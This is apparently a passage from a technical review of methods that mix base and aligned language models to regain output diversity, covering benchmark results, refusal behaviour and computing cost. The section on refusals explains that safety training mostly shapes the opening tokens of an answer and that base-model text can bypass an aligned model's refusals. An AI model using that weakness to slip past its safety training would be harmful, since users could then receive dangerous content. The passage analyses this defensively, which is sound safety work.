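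Such a test would need both an aligned model at normal settings and one that edits its own first drafts, to separate the benefit of the base model from the benefit of editing. Readers would also need to rate originality and pleasantness separately, before and after the edit. If West and Potts had asked only which poem readers preferred, they would have found that the base model won one contest in four, but not that it wrote the most original poem every time.

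## What do quality and safety lose when base-model text comes back?

People need a model to answer the question they asked, get its facts right, reason soundly and decline some requests, and developers train aligned models to do these things. Letting a base model write part of an answer may add an odd line that improves a poem, but it can also undo some of the effects of that training.

Feng and colleagues measured the losses in quality and safety most broadly. They ran 18 tests on each of Switch Generation's three 8-billion-parameter checkpoints from 2024 alone, then on several combinations of them.

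### How base-model answers fail

The most basic fault of base-model text is ignoring the request. One exam question gave two passages on the idea that a comet or asteroid chilled the Earth 13,000 years ago and asked how both authors characterise it. The base model replied with a string of option letters, made up another question on the same subject and answered that instead.

When asked for the sum of the odd integers from 11 to 39, the base model wrote out a slightly different question three times, each time with the same wrong answer. The aligned model tried to solve the problem but classed 25 and 35 as even and got 276. Switch Generation got the correct sum, 375. Feng and colleagues picked these examples because each of the three models failed on its own, so the aligned model's mistake isn't typical of it.

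The next table covers four of the 18 tests. Alpaca rates responses to open-ended instructions. TruthfulQA is multiple-choice here. CocoNot checks whether a model declines requests it shouldn't simply carry out, including unanswerable and unsafe ones.

| System | GSM8K (maths) | Alpaca | TruthfulQA | CocoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.2 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 37.2 | 52.4 | 30.6 | 64.0 |
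| Aligned model | 56.8 | 57.5 | 29.0 | 53.1 |
| Equal mixture of all three models' logits | 38.3 | 28.5 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Modified proxy-tuning | 44.5 | 37.3 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Debate between the models | 46.9 | 52.4 | 16.9 | 40.9 |
| Router that picks one model per answer | 48.1 | 44.0 | 34.4 | 57.6 |
| Averaged parameters | 58.1 | 54.9 | 33.1 | 66.0 |

The low TruthfulQA scores probably reflect answer format more than false beliefs. Random guessing would get roughly a fifth of the questions right, yet the base model scored 10.4 percent and the logit mixture 9.1, which suggests that the scoring program often found no usable answer in the text. Even the aligned model scored only 11.9 percent on AGIEval, a set of mostly multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing should also do better.

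CocoNot has a similar limitation because its scoring program checks for fixed word patterns. A base model that ignores a dangerous request and rambles about something else counts as failing to decline it, even though it gives no dangerous information. The 11.9 percent score therefore overstates how often the base model would do harm.

Refusals seem to come mainly from instruction tuning, since the instruction-tuned model scored 64.0 and later training lowered the score to 53.1. A combined system that includes the instruction-tuned model might therefore refuse more requests than one that combines only the base and aligned models.

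### Why the logit mixture did so badly

The logit mixture weighted the three models equally. Their separate CocoNot scores average 43.0, but the mixture scored 16.7. It also scored 13 points below the models' average on Alpaca and slightly below the base model alone on TruthfulQA. It came close to the average only on GSM8K.

Feng and colleagues don't explain this, but a property of the geometric mixture may. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, one model can nearly veto a token that the others favour. Suppose an answer is complete, and the two tuned models each give a 90 percent probability to the marker that ends it. The base model, which expects the page to go on, gives the marker 0.1 percent. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the mixture gives the marker

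$$\frac{0.9^{2/3}\times 0.001^{1/3}}{0.9^{2/3}\times 0.001^{1/3}+0.1^{2/3}\times 0.999^{1/3}}\approx 0.30$$

The answer now has only a 30 percent chance of stopping where both tuned models would stop. The same can happen to any behavior learned in alignment that has a very low probability under the base model, such as using the expected format for a multiple-choice answer.

These results don't rule out better mixtures. Feng and colleagues used fixed weights, and Peeperkorn and colleagues' shortlist would at least have excluded tokens to which the aligned model assigns very low probability.

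### A different kind of proxy-tuning

The proxy-tuning scores are even less useful as evidence about base-model text, because Feng and colleagues changed the method. Instead of using a small pair to steer a large base model, they took three models of the same size and computed the logits as

$$z = z_{\text{best}} + (z_{\text{best}} - z_{\text{worst}})$$

The base model scored lowest of the three on all four tests in the table, so the formula counts a tuned model twice and subtracts the base model. This corresponds to α = 2 in the earlier formula for a single pair. It makes the text differ more from the base model's than the tuned model's own text does.

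The CocoNot score of 7.3 therefore can't show that base-model text weakens refusals. More likely, the subtraction damaged the text, as Liu, Guo and colleagues found it did when they raised the weight far above 1.

### Why switching loses less

Switch Generation scored 59.6 percent on GSM8K, against 56.8 for the aligned model. With 1,000 questions, chance could explain that difference, so switching did not measurably harm the model's maths. On TruthfulQA, the aligned model scored 29.0 percent, while Switch Generation scored 34.0 with one router trained on all the tasks and 39.2 with a router trained for that test. It also had the best CocoNot score of any method, which puts it above the 66.0 scored by parameter averaging.

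Part of the explanation is that each segment is sampled from a single model's distribution. The base model can write a poor sentence, but it can't block a token that the aligned model chooses. Any refusal and the final answer are also usually in the aligned model's first and last segments.

The rest comes from training the router. Random switching still beat the logit mixture on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but on GSM8K it scored 12 points below the aligned model alone.

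Feng and colleagues trained the router on the same kinds of test they used to judge it. For CocoNot, it therefore learned which checkpoint leads to the phrases that the scoring program accepts, and it might do worse on other kinds of dangerous request. The gain over the aligned model may also come more from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, which did well on this test, than from the base model.

Feng and colleagues avoid that complication in one experiment by leaving out the instruction-tuned model. With only the base and aligned models to choose from, and no retraining of the router, the system scored 32.6 percent on TruthfulQA and 45.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The better of the two models scored 29.0 and 38.1. So the base model can help even on tests with right answers, although they report results for this version on only three tests, none of them about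 safety.

Across TruthfulQA, BIG-Bench Hard and AbstainQA (discussed below), switching solved 10.7 percent of problems that no model solved alone, but failed on 8.2 percent that at least one model had solved. Some of these gains and losses would occur without switching, because answers are sampled at random and a second attempt by the same model would also change which problems it solved.

Switching lowered quality in open-ended writing. On a poetry test based on West and Potts's work, it scored about 70 points, compared with 77.7 for the aligned model and 24.6 for the base model. On Alpaca, no combination matched the aligned model.

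### The price of variety in open-ended answers

A single quality score is not very informative for open-ended prompts, because BACo's user can choose how much quality to give up. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each system at many settings, plotted diversity against quality and measured the area under the curve, which they call *coverage*. A coverage of 1 would mean the greatest possible diversity with no loss from the aligned model's normal quality.

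The table averages coverage over eleven measures of diversity and two of quality. For the aligned model, the curve comes from varying the temperature.

| Task and model pair | Aligned | Nudging | BACo |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (Llama-3-8B) | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.474 |
| WildChat (Llama-3-8B) | 0.165 | 0.408 | 0.463 |
| Film stories (Llama-3-8B) | 0.194 | 0.199 | 0.271 |
| NoveltyBench (OLMo-2-7B) | 0.209 | 0.281 | 0.236 |

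On every task, BACo loses less quality than a higher temperature does for the same amount of variety. But its advantage is small for long stories, and with the OLMo-2 pair Nudging had higher coverage than BACo. The paper nevertheless describes BACo as consistently ahead of the other methods with OLMo-2. BACo did lead there on a second measure, how much of the best achievable trade-off each method supplies.

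Wang and colleagues also show how much variety can be gained with roughly no loss of quality. In their comparison with 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, BACo's average reward matched that of the aligned model with min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one. At that reward, about 15 percent of BACo's output fell in the range they consider genuinely diverse, with a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8 percent for min-p and 5 percent for nucleus sampling. Most of BACo's answers still resembled one another.

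Tasks with checkable answers gave similar results. On IFEval, where a program can check whether an answer follows the instructions, BACo's answers varied more than the aligned model's at the same accuracy. The same was true on GSM8K. In conversations of several turns, BACo's answers also varied more at the same quality scores.

For GSM8K, Wang and colleagues emphasise that BACo kept a pass@10 of about 90 percent. Pass@10 can stay high even when single answers become much less accurate. If every problem were equally hard, 21 percent accuracy per attempt would give a pass@10 of about 90 percent, since $1-0.79^{10}$ is about 0.9. They also measured ordinary accuracy, and BACo matched an aligned model at a raised temperature, but that doesn't show how far BACo falls below the same model at its normal settings.

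### Why the opening matters for refusals

Base and aligned models differ most in the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) also found this pattern in Llama and Gemma models and linked it to refusals. Safe answers often open with phrases like "I cannot" or "I apologize", and even an unaligned model tends to continue safely from such an opening. Developers can therefore make a model appear safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

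*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls the first tokens of a successful refusal *safety trigger tokens* and notes that different harmful requests can lead to different ones. A combined system therefore can't rely on one fixed opening phrase and needs the aligned model to evaluate each request.

So it matters which model writes the beginning. Feng and colleagues warn that most base models lack safety training and that including one might override the aligned model's safeguards.

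BACo's rule that the aligned model writes the first token offers some protection, but Wang and colleagues adopted it to improve quality, not safety. One token may do little to determine whether the model refuses, because "I" can begin either a refusal or an ordinary reply. If the base model is uncertain about what follows, the router lets it write the second word. In Switch Generation, the aligned model writes the first 50 tokens, which is enough for a complete refusal.

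That longer opening limits how much diversity short answers can regain. When Feng and colleagues asked for random numbers, the distance from an even spread was 0.26 for the base model and 0.42 for the aligned model, where lower is better. Switch Generation scored 0.41 or 0.44, depending on the router, so it regained essentially no diversity. Film reviews are long enough for the base model to take part, and there Switch Generation's diversity score was at least 14.1, compared with 0.9 for the aligned model and 13.8 for the base model.

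An aligned opening also can't prevent harm that appears later, such as when an innocent request for a story leads to a passage with real instructions for a crime. Hu and colleagues found that steering only near the start was partly effective, which suggests that the opening isn't the only part that matters.

The aligned model may still be able to recognise the problem at that stage. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports stronger refusals when the marker that opens an assistant's turn is inserted partway through an answer than when only the prompt is checked. A simple classifier can distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's internal state at this marker, where the signal is much stronger than at the tokens of the answer itself.

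A combined system could have the aligned model check the shared text at intervals, including the parts the base model wrote. Neither BACo nor Switch Generation includes such a check.

### How much base-model text gets through

The arrangements differ in whether the aligned model ever reviews what the base model has written.

| Arrangement | Who writes the opening | What the aligned model does with base-model text |
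|---|---|---|
| Base-Refine | Aligned model | Reads the whole draft and rewrites it |
| Tandem model | Base model | Reads whole drafts and returns one unchanged |
| Logit mixing | Both | Affects each token's probability but doesn't review the text |
| BACo | Aligned model, for one token | Continues the text but doesn't review it |
| Switch Generation | Aligned model, for 50 tokens | Continues the text but doesn't review it |

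When base-model text is used only for internal drafts, an aligned model reads the whole draft before the reader sees anything. This looks like the strongest protection, but the aligned model doesn't necessarily check the draft for safety. Base-Refine discards no drafts, and a tandem model that isn't allowed to reject every candidate has to return a harmful one if all of them are harmful. Anyone offering these methods to the public would have to add an instruction to reject unsafe drafts and a way to return no answer.

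Seeing a base model's text may also affect the aligned model. In the debate arrangement, where the models respond to one another's answers, the CocoNot score was 40.9, 12 points lower than for the aligned model alone. This is only a rough guide to Base-Refine, because all three models take part in a debate and the base model has more than one chance to influence the result.

A classifier that checks finished answers works with any of these arrangements, including logit mixing, but the software has to hold each answer back until the check is complete. Wang and colleagues recommend standard filtering or moderation and describe BACo as unsuitable for safety-critical uses, but the main text of their paper reports no safety test. They also criticise methods that retrain a model for diversity because changing its output distribution can compromise safety. The same concern applies to BACo, which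 also changes the output distribution.

People who want variety usually request many answers, which makes them more likely to get a harmful one. If each answer independently has a 0.5 percent chance of being harmful, a set of ten contains at least one harmful answer about 5 percent of the time, and a training set of 1,000 items would contain about five. The risk is much lower with an aligned model that gives nearly the same safe answer every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that greater diversity might amplify harmful output when there are no safeguards.

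Feng and colleagues' 18 tests include CocoNot, which measures refusals, but none measures the toxicity or bias of what a model writes. Alignment can shift bias instead of removing it. In Mohammadi's experiment, the base model invented mostly male customers and the aligned model mostly female ones, so bringing back the base model would replace a skew toward women with a skew toward men.

Wang and colleagues expect that combining the two models adds little risk of repeating private training data beyond the risk each model already has. However, someone who is used to an aligned model alone also takes on the base model's risk.

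### Where the base model does better

On some tests, the aligned model alone does worse than the base model. AbstainQA measures whether a model declines to answer when it would be wrong and answers when it would be right. The base model made the correct decision on 62.9 percent of questions, the instruction-tuned model on 49.4 percent and the aligned model on 44.4 percent. With only 178 questions, the margin of error for a difference is about 10 points, which is smaller than the 18.5-point gap between the base and aligned models.

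A model that can answer few of the questions correctly can still score well on this measure by declining most of them, because declining is then usually right. The base model's score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at identifying which questions it can answer.

Combining the models improved decisions in some cases and made them much worse in others. Switch Generation made the right decision 74.2 percent of the time with a router trained for this test and 60.7 percent with the general router. The logit mixture was right only 12.9 percent of the time, far below any of its three components, which again suggests that many of its answers were unusable.

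The base model also did about as well as the aligned model on two of the three reasoning tests. It scored 38.1 percent to the aligned model's 35.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, and 44.5 to 41.8 on NLGraph, which describes networks in words and asks whether two points are connected or how far apart they are. Both differences are within the margin of error. The base model was clearly worse only on the maths problems, though Feng and colleagues had expected it to be worse at reasoning.

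They also cite earlier evidence that base models are better *calibrated*, meaning that their probabilities more closely match how often they are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 60 percent probability, about 60 percent of those answers are correct.

The preference-training formula shows how calibration can be lost. Suppose a base model assigns one answer a probability of 60 percent and its only rival 40 percent, and these probabilities are accurate. If raters slightly prefer the first answer because it sounds more plausible, a reward gap of 0.2 with β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 7.4. The aligned model then gives that answer 92 percent of the time, although it is still right only 60 percent of the time. Mixing the two models' logits would bring the probability back down, but none of the 18 tests measures calibration directly, so they don't show whether any of the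 combinations restores it.

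## What does running two models cost, and where is it possible?

The gain in variety has to justify the extra resources a second model needs. Those depend on how many tokens the models generate, how many they read, and how much memory their parameters take up. Generating tokens is slower than reading them because a model has to run once for every token it generates, but can process a whole prompt or draft in a single run.

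### A worked comparison

Suppose someone wants 1,000 acceptable answers of 300 tokens each, from prompts of 200 tokens. For every method except the tandem model, assume that 80 percent of finished answers pass a quality check, so the software has to produce 1,250. For the tandem model, at the earlier rate of 20 percent acceptable drafts, 83 percent of sets of eight contain at least one acceptable draft. With a selector that always picks an acceptable draft when there is one, the tandem model needs about 1,202 sets.

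In the table, $P$ is the length of the prompt, $L$ the length of the answer and $N$ the number of drafts. A written token counts once for each model that runs to produce it, so every token written with logit mixing counts twice.

| Method | Written per answer | Read per answer | Written in total | Read in total | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | $L$ | $P$ | 0.38 million | 0.25 million | One |
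| Base-Refine | $2L$ | $2P+L$ | 0.75 million | 0.88 million | One at a time |
| Tandem, 8 drafts | $NL$ | $2P+NL$ | 2.9 million | 3.4 million | One at a time |
| Logit mixing | $2L$ | $2P$ | 0.75 million | 0.5 million | Two |
| BACo | up to $2L$ | $2P$ | up to 0.75 million | 0.5 million | Two |
| Switch Generation | $L$ | up to $4P+3L$ | 0.38 million | up to 2.1 million | Four |

The tandem model uses by far the most computation because it discards seven of every eight drafts. Kang and colleagues also have the aligned model copy out its choice, which adds 0.36 million written tokens. Having it return the draft's number instead would avoid this. A filter that stops at the first acceptable draft needs an average of five drafts per answer, for a total of 1.5 million written tokens.

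Base-Refine and tandem models can work through a large job in two stages. The base model writes all the drafts, then the software unloads it and loads the aligned model. This suits building a data set, but a chatbot that must reply at once needs both models loaded.

The totals depend heavily on the acceptance rate. If it were 34 to 49 percent, as in Ericsson's combined system, Base-Refine would need between 2,000 and 3,000 drafts, and the two models would write 1.2 to 1.8 million tokens.

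The size of the models also matters. Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning use three models, as *Fast and Slow Generating* (2024) points out, but two of them are small. Adding two 7-billion-parameter models to a 70-billion-parameter base model increases the number of parameters by 20 percent, whereas adding a second 70-billion-parameter model doubles it.

### Measured times and memory

Wang and colleagues timed BACo and several alternatives on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The last column estimates answer length by multiplying their average time by their average speed.

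| Method | Seconds per answer | Tokens per second | Peak memory | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | 9.8 | 40.0 | 15.1 GiB | 390 |
| Pooling answers from both models | 10.9 | 34.8 | 15.4 GiB | 380 |
| BACo | 22.9 | 19.2 | 29.2 GiB | 440 |
| Logit mixing | 25.5 | 20.1 | 30.1 GiB | 510 |
| Asking for varied answers in sequence | 90.5 | 4.1 | 15.5 GiB | 370 |

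BACo uses nearly twice the memory of the aligned model and takes 2.3 times as long per answer, partly because its answers are longer. Per token, it takes 2.1 times as long, close to the doubling that Wang and colleagues give as the worst case.

Logit mixing is slightly faster per token than BACo and takes longer only because it writes more. Its times varied by just half a second, compared with four or five seconds for BACo and the aligned model, so nearly all its answers must have been about the same length. This suggests that they ran on until they hit a limit, which would fit the earlier calculation in which a base model's low probability for the end marker kept a mixture from stopping.

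The 90.5 seconds for sequential answers is probably misleading. In this method, the aligned model writes ten answers one after another in a single conversation, with the earlier ones in view. The time is about nine times that of one ordinary answer, and the speed is calculated from only the tokens in the final output, so the 90.5 seconds seems to cover the whole conversation. Divided by ten, that is about 9 seconds per answer, no slower than an ordinary answer from the aligned model.

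On that reading, ten answers would take 90 seconds with the sequential method and 229 seconds with BACo if BACo wrote them one at a time. But BACo can write all ten at once, which the sequential method can't do. The sequential method also supplied only 1.1 percent of the best trade-offs between diversity and quality on NoveltyBench.

All the methods ran on the same chip with the same general-purpose software library, so the comparison between BACo and logit mixing is reasonably fair. It is less informative about commercial services, which normally process many answers in one batch so that each time the chip loads the model's parameters, it can use them for every answer.

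Memory limits how many answers fit in a batch. For each answer, a model keeps a *cache* of intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text at every step. Two 8-billion-parameter models leave less room for caches, and each answer needs two caches, one from each model. If caches filled the rest of an 80-gigabyte chip, a two-model system could handle a little under 40 percent as many answers at once as a single model. Wang and colleagues describe their code as a prototype not yet optimised for speed, and their timings don't cover a busy server.

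### The cost of a distinct good answer

The fair unit is the cost per distinct good answer, because someone who pays for variety wants answers that are both acceptable and different from one another. Seconds per answer and tokens per second don't show how many such answers a user gets for the money. No published study of these methods seems to report the cost per distinct good answer.

In Wang and colleagues' pilot, the aligned Llama model gave 2.58 different answers in ten. At 9.8 seconds per answer, each different one took 38 seconds. By this rough estimate, BACo would take the same time per different answer if ten of its answers included about six different ones.

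But that test is too easy, because in the time BACo takes to write ten answers, the aligned model could write 23, which would probably include more than 2.58 different ones. The number depends on how often the aligned model's rarer answers turn up. A fair experiment would give every method the same computing time, discard the poor answers and count the different ones that remain. It would have to include the sequential method, which may be the strongest low-compute competitor.

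### Checking several tokens at once

*Speculative decoding* is a standard way to speed up a single large model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in one run. A rule for accepting or replacing each token ensures that the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* cites two- to threefold reductions in waiting time.

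*Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the technique to mixtures of two models. In the earlier mixing example, the aligned model gives Maine 90 percent and the equal arithmetic mixture gives it 65 percent. If the aligned model proposes Maine, the software accepts it with probability 65/90, or 72 percent. If the software rejects Maine, it draws a replacement from Utah, Ohio and the junk token, in proportion to how much more probability each has in the mixture than in the aligned model. Each token is then chosen with exactly the probability the mixture gives it.

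If $q$ is the proposing model's distribution and $r$ is the mixture, the share of proposals that the software accepts is

$$\alpha = \sum_i \min(q_i, r_i)$$

In the example, $\alpha$ is 75 percent whichever model proposes. For an arithmetic mixture with equal weights, $\alpha$ cannot fall below 50 percent, because the mixture gives each token at least half the probability that either model gives it. For a geometric mixture, $\alpha$ can fall below 50 percent.

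Two models of the same size gain little if one always drafts and the other always checks, because the drafting model is as slow as the checking one. Fu and colleagues therefore make them alternate. When one model checks a token, the same run also gives its distribution for the next position. The software draws a token from that distribution and passes it to the other model as a new proposal. As long as the software accepts the proposals, each run of either model yields one token. Under their formula, the speed-up over ordinary mixing for equally large models that propose one token at a time is

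$$\frac{2}{2-\alpha}$$

This gives 1.6 for the example and 1.33 for the worst case of an equal arithmetic mixture. If the models always agreed, the value would be 2, and the mixture would run as fast as a single model.

Measurements by Fu and colleagues fit the formula. One pair they tested was Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model built from it, both from 2023. With the improved version, an equal arithmetic mixture of the two ran 1.58 times as fast as ordinary mixing on programming, 1.52 times on school maths, 1.41 times on a test of general knowledge and 1.46 times on news summaries. If ordinary mixing runs at half the speed of one model, the improved version runs at 70 to 79 percent of the single model's speed.

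In all of Fu and colleagues' two-model mixtures of this kind, the speedups were largest for programming and smallest for knowledge questions and summaries. They explain that strictly formatted output leaves the models less room to disagree. Requests for varied writing are likely to see some of the smallest speedups, since people use a base model there because it disagrees with the aligned one.

The idea also works when subtracting one model's scores from another's. *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023) had already combined speculation with subtraction, using a small model both to propose tokens and to correct a larger one. In Fu and colleagues' tests of subtraction, the speed-up ranged from 1.11x to 2.23x. They didn't test proxy-tuning, which both adds and subtracts scores.

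Wang and colleagues suggest speculative decoding for BACo but haven't tried it. In one possible version, the aligned model would write several tokens ahead, and the base model would process them in a single run, which gives its top probability at every position. The software would keep the tokens before the first position that BACo's rules assign to the base model, and the base model would write the token at that position. The output would follow the same distribution as ordinary BACo, because the aligned model would have written the kept tokens anyway. The savings should be largest in the later parts of long answers, where the base model rarely writes.

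*Beyond the Target* (2026) treats disagreement between the two models as useful. Its method, CoSpec, sometimes keeps a drafted token that ordinary speculative decoding would reject, if the token seems likely to lead to a better final result. This resembles BACo's use of the base model, but CoSpec is designed to produce correct answers, and a version designed to produce varied ones would need a different rule for keeping tokens.

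The paper's baseline results also show that a smaller drafting model can give a larger speedup. On school maths, ordinary speculative decoding ran 1.41 times as fast as the large model alone with a 4-billion-parameter drafter, and 1.22 times as fast with an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Sharing parameters and caches

BACo needs extra memory mostly to hold a second full set of parameters. Wang and colleagues propose replacing the aligned model with the base model plus an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters that alignment training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. Turning the adapter off would give the base model again, so the two models together would need little more memory than one.

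This would not remove the second run at each token. It also wouldn't work directly with most of the pairs in this research, because their developers published two full sets of parameters. Someone would have to train an adapter, and the resulting aligned model might be better or worse than the developer's own.

Sharing a cache between the models is harder because a base model and its aligned version compute different intermediate results from the same text. Using one model's cache in the other is therefore an approximation that could change the next-token distribution. Wang and colleagues list cache sharing as a possible improvement and cite work on other systems, but do not report testing it in BACo. A safer way to save computation is for each model to keep its own cache of the prompt and reuse it for all ten answers.

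### Calling the second model less often

Switch Generation runs its router only once every 50 tokens. Feng and colleagues add that processing many requests in parallel on several chips raises output per hour. This parallel processing shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation for each answer.

If BACo based its decisions on the aligned model's uncertainty instead of the base model's, the base model would run only when it was its turn to generate text. It would first use a single pass to process the text added since it last ran. But Wang and colleagues found such rules less effective.

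Because the base model writes mostly near the beginning, the software could also run both models for the first 50 tokens of a 300-token answer and only the aligned model after that. This would take 350 runs instead of 600, and about 17 percent more computation than the aligned model alone. Nobody seems to have tested how much variety this would preserve, and the later items in a list of ideas would probably be less varied.

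### Training one model on the combined output

A developer can also use the combined system only to produce training data. Feng and colleagues generated answers with Switch Generation, fine-tuned the aligned model on them, and then ran that model by itself. The fine-tuned model kept 57.5 percent of the improvement that Switch Generation achieved.

The reported inference cost is a quarter of the original, because one model replaces three checkpoints and a router. That figure is accurate for memory, but the saving in computation is probably smaller, since only one of the three checkpoints writes each segment. The developer also has to generate the data and train on it once.

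Researchers have tested only this remedy on a system that switches between base and aligned models, though they have shown that the speculative method works for mixing. But the 57.5 percent is a share of the gain in benchmark scores, and most of those benchmarks measure single answers. Variety may be harder to transfer, since one example of a new comparison was not enough to change the metaphors that Fortier and colleagues' fine-tuned model used. If the training set contains only one answer per prompt, the model might learn the combined system's style without learning to vary its answers.

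### What access each method needs

The cheapest design on paper is no use if the models' owners don't provide what it requires.

| Method | What it needs from the base model | What it needs from the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base-Refine, tandem model | Finished text | Finished text |
| Switch Generation | The next segment of a partial answer | The same |
| BACo, punctuation rule | The next token | The next token |
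| BACo, probability rule | The next token and the top token's probability | The next token |
| Logit mixing | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | The same |

Methods that exchange finished text are the easiest to arrange. The two models can run on different services and come from different companies, so Zhu and colleagues could refine Llama drafts with GPT-4o. Token-level methods are impractical over a network, even where a service provides the information they need, because a 300-token answer could take hundreds of requests. In practice, these methods need two open models running on the user's own machines.

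Matched pairs of base and aligned models are available at moderate sizes. Kang and colleagues used pairs from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, and Choraria and colleagues used pairs from OLMo-3 and Nemotron-3. All of these models have 30 billion parameters or fewer. Developers don't always publish the base model along with the aligned one, so anyone hoping to use one of the largest open models of 2026 would first need to check whether its base model is available.

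Commercial services need the same check. OpenAI once offered davinci, the base model used in Padmakumar and He's essay experiment, and the *First Cloth* test used GPT-4's base model. These examples don't show that ordinary customers can now buy access to a current base model or to any model's full next-token probabilities.

A second aligned model is a poor substitute for a base model. Wang and colleagues ran BACo's best rules on two aligned Llama models, with 8 billion and 11 billion parameters. On NoveltyBench, this pair's coverage was 0.014, compared with 0.474 for the base and aligned pair and 0.200 for a single aligned model at different temperatures. This was only one pair, but the result suggests that the benefit comes from including a base model rather than from switching between models.

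### How "base" are recent base models?

Some developers now train models on instructions and worked reasoning before alignment. This could reduce the variety of a base model's output in the same way as assistant-written text from the web.

*FineInstructions* (2026) used about 4.3 million templates to turn the documents of an existing pretraining collection into roughly 1.08 billion synthetic instructions. About half came from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of questions and answers, and most of the rest came from templates based on Reddit questions and people's chats with language models. No template accounted for more than 0.09 percent of the total. The instructions are therefore varied, but this doesn't show how much a model trained on them would vary its answers to a single prompt. The project also doesn't show that any particular base model was trained on such data.

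*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models with four stages of "mid-training" between pretraining and alignment. The developers add synthetic data to widen the range of text the model can produce, which they expect will prepare it better for later training. They treat diversity as the main constraint because trillions of tokens of synthetic text easily collapse into a few repeated patterns, and they keep synthetic examples that contain mistakes. So synthetic data before alignment needn't narrow a model, although the benefit of a broader base is their hypothesis.

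Mid-training also makes it less clear which checkpoint to use. A checkpoint from before mid-training may produce more varied output but follow prompts less well, while one from after it may need less correction. Wang and colleagues suspect that intermediate checkpoints could work better than the usual base and aligned pair, but leave that for later research.

A model's label doesn't establish how varied its usable answers are, so someone considering a pair could run a small test. They could sample ten answers from each model for a few dozen of their own prompts, then count the different usable answers from each. If the base model produces only slightly more, a second model is unlikely to be worth its cost.
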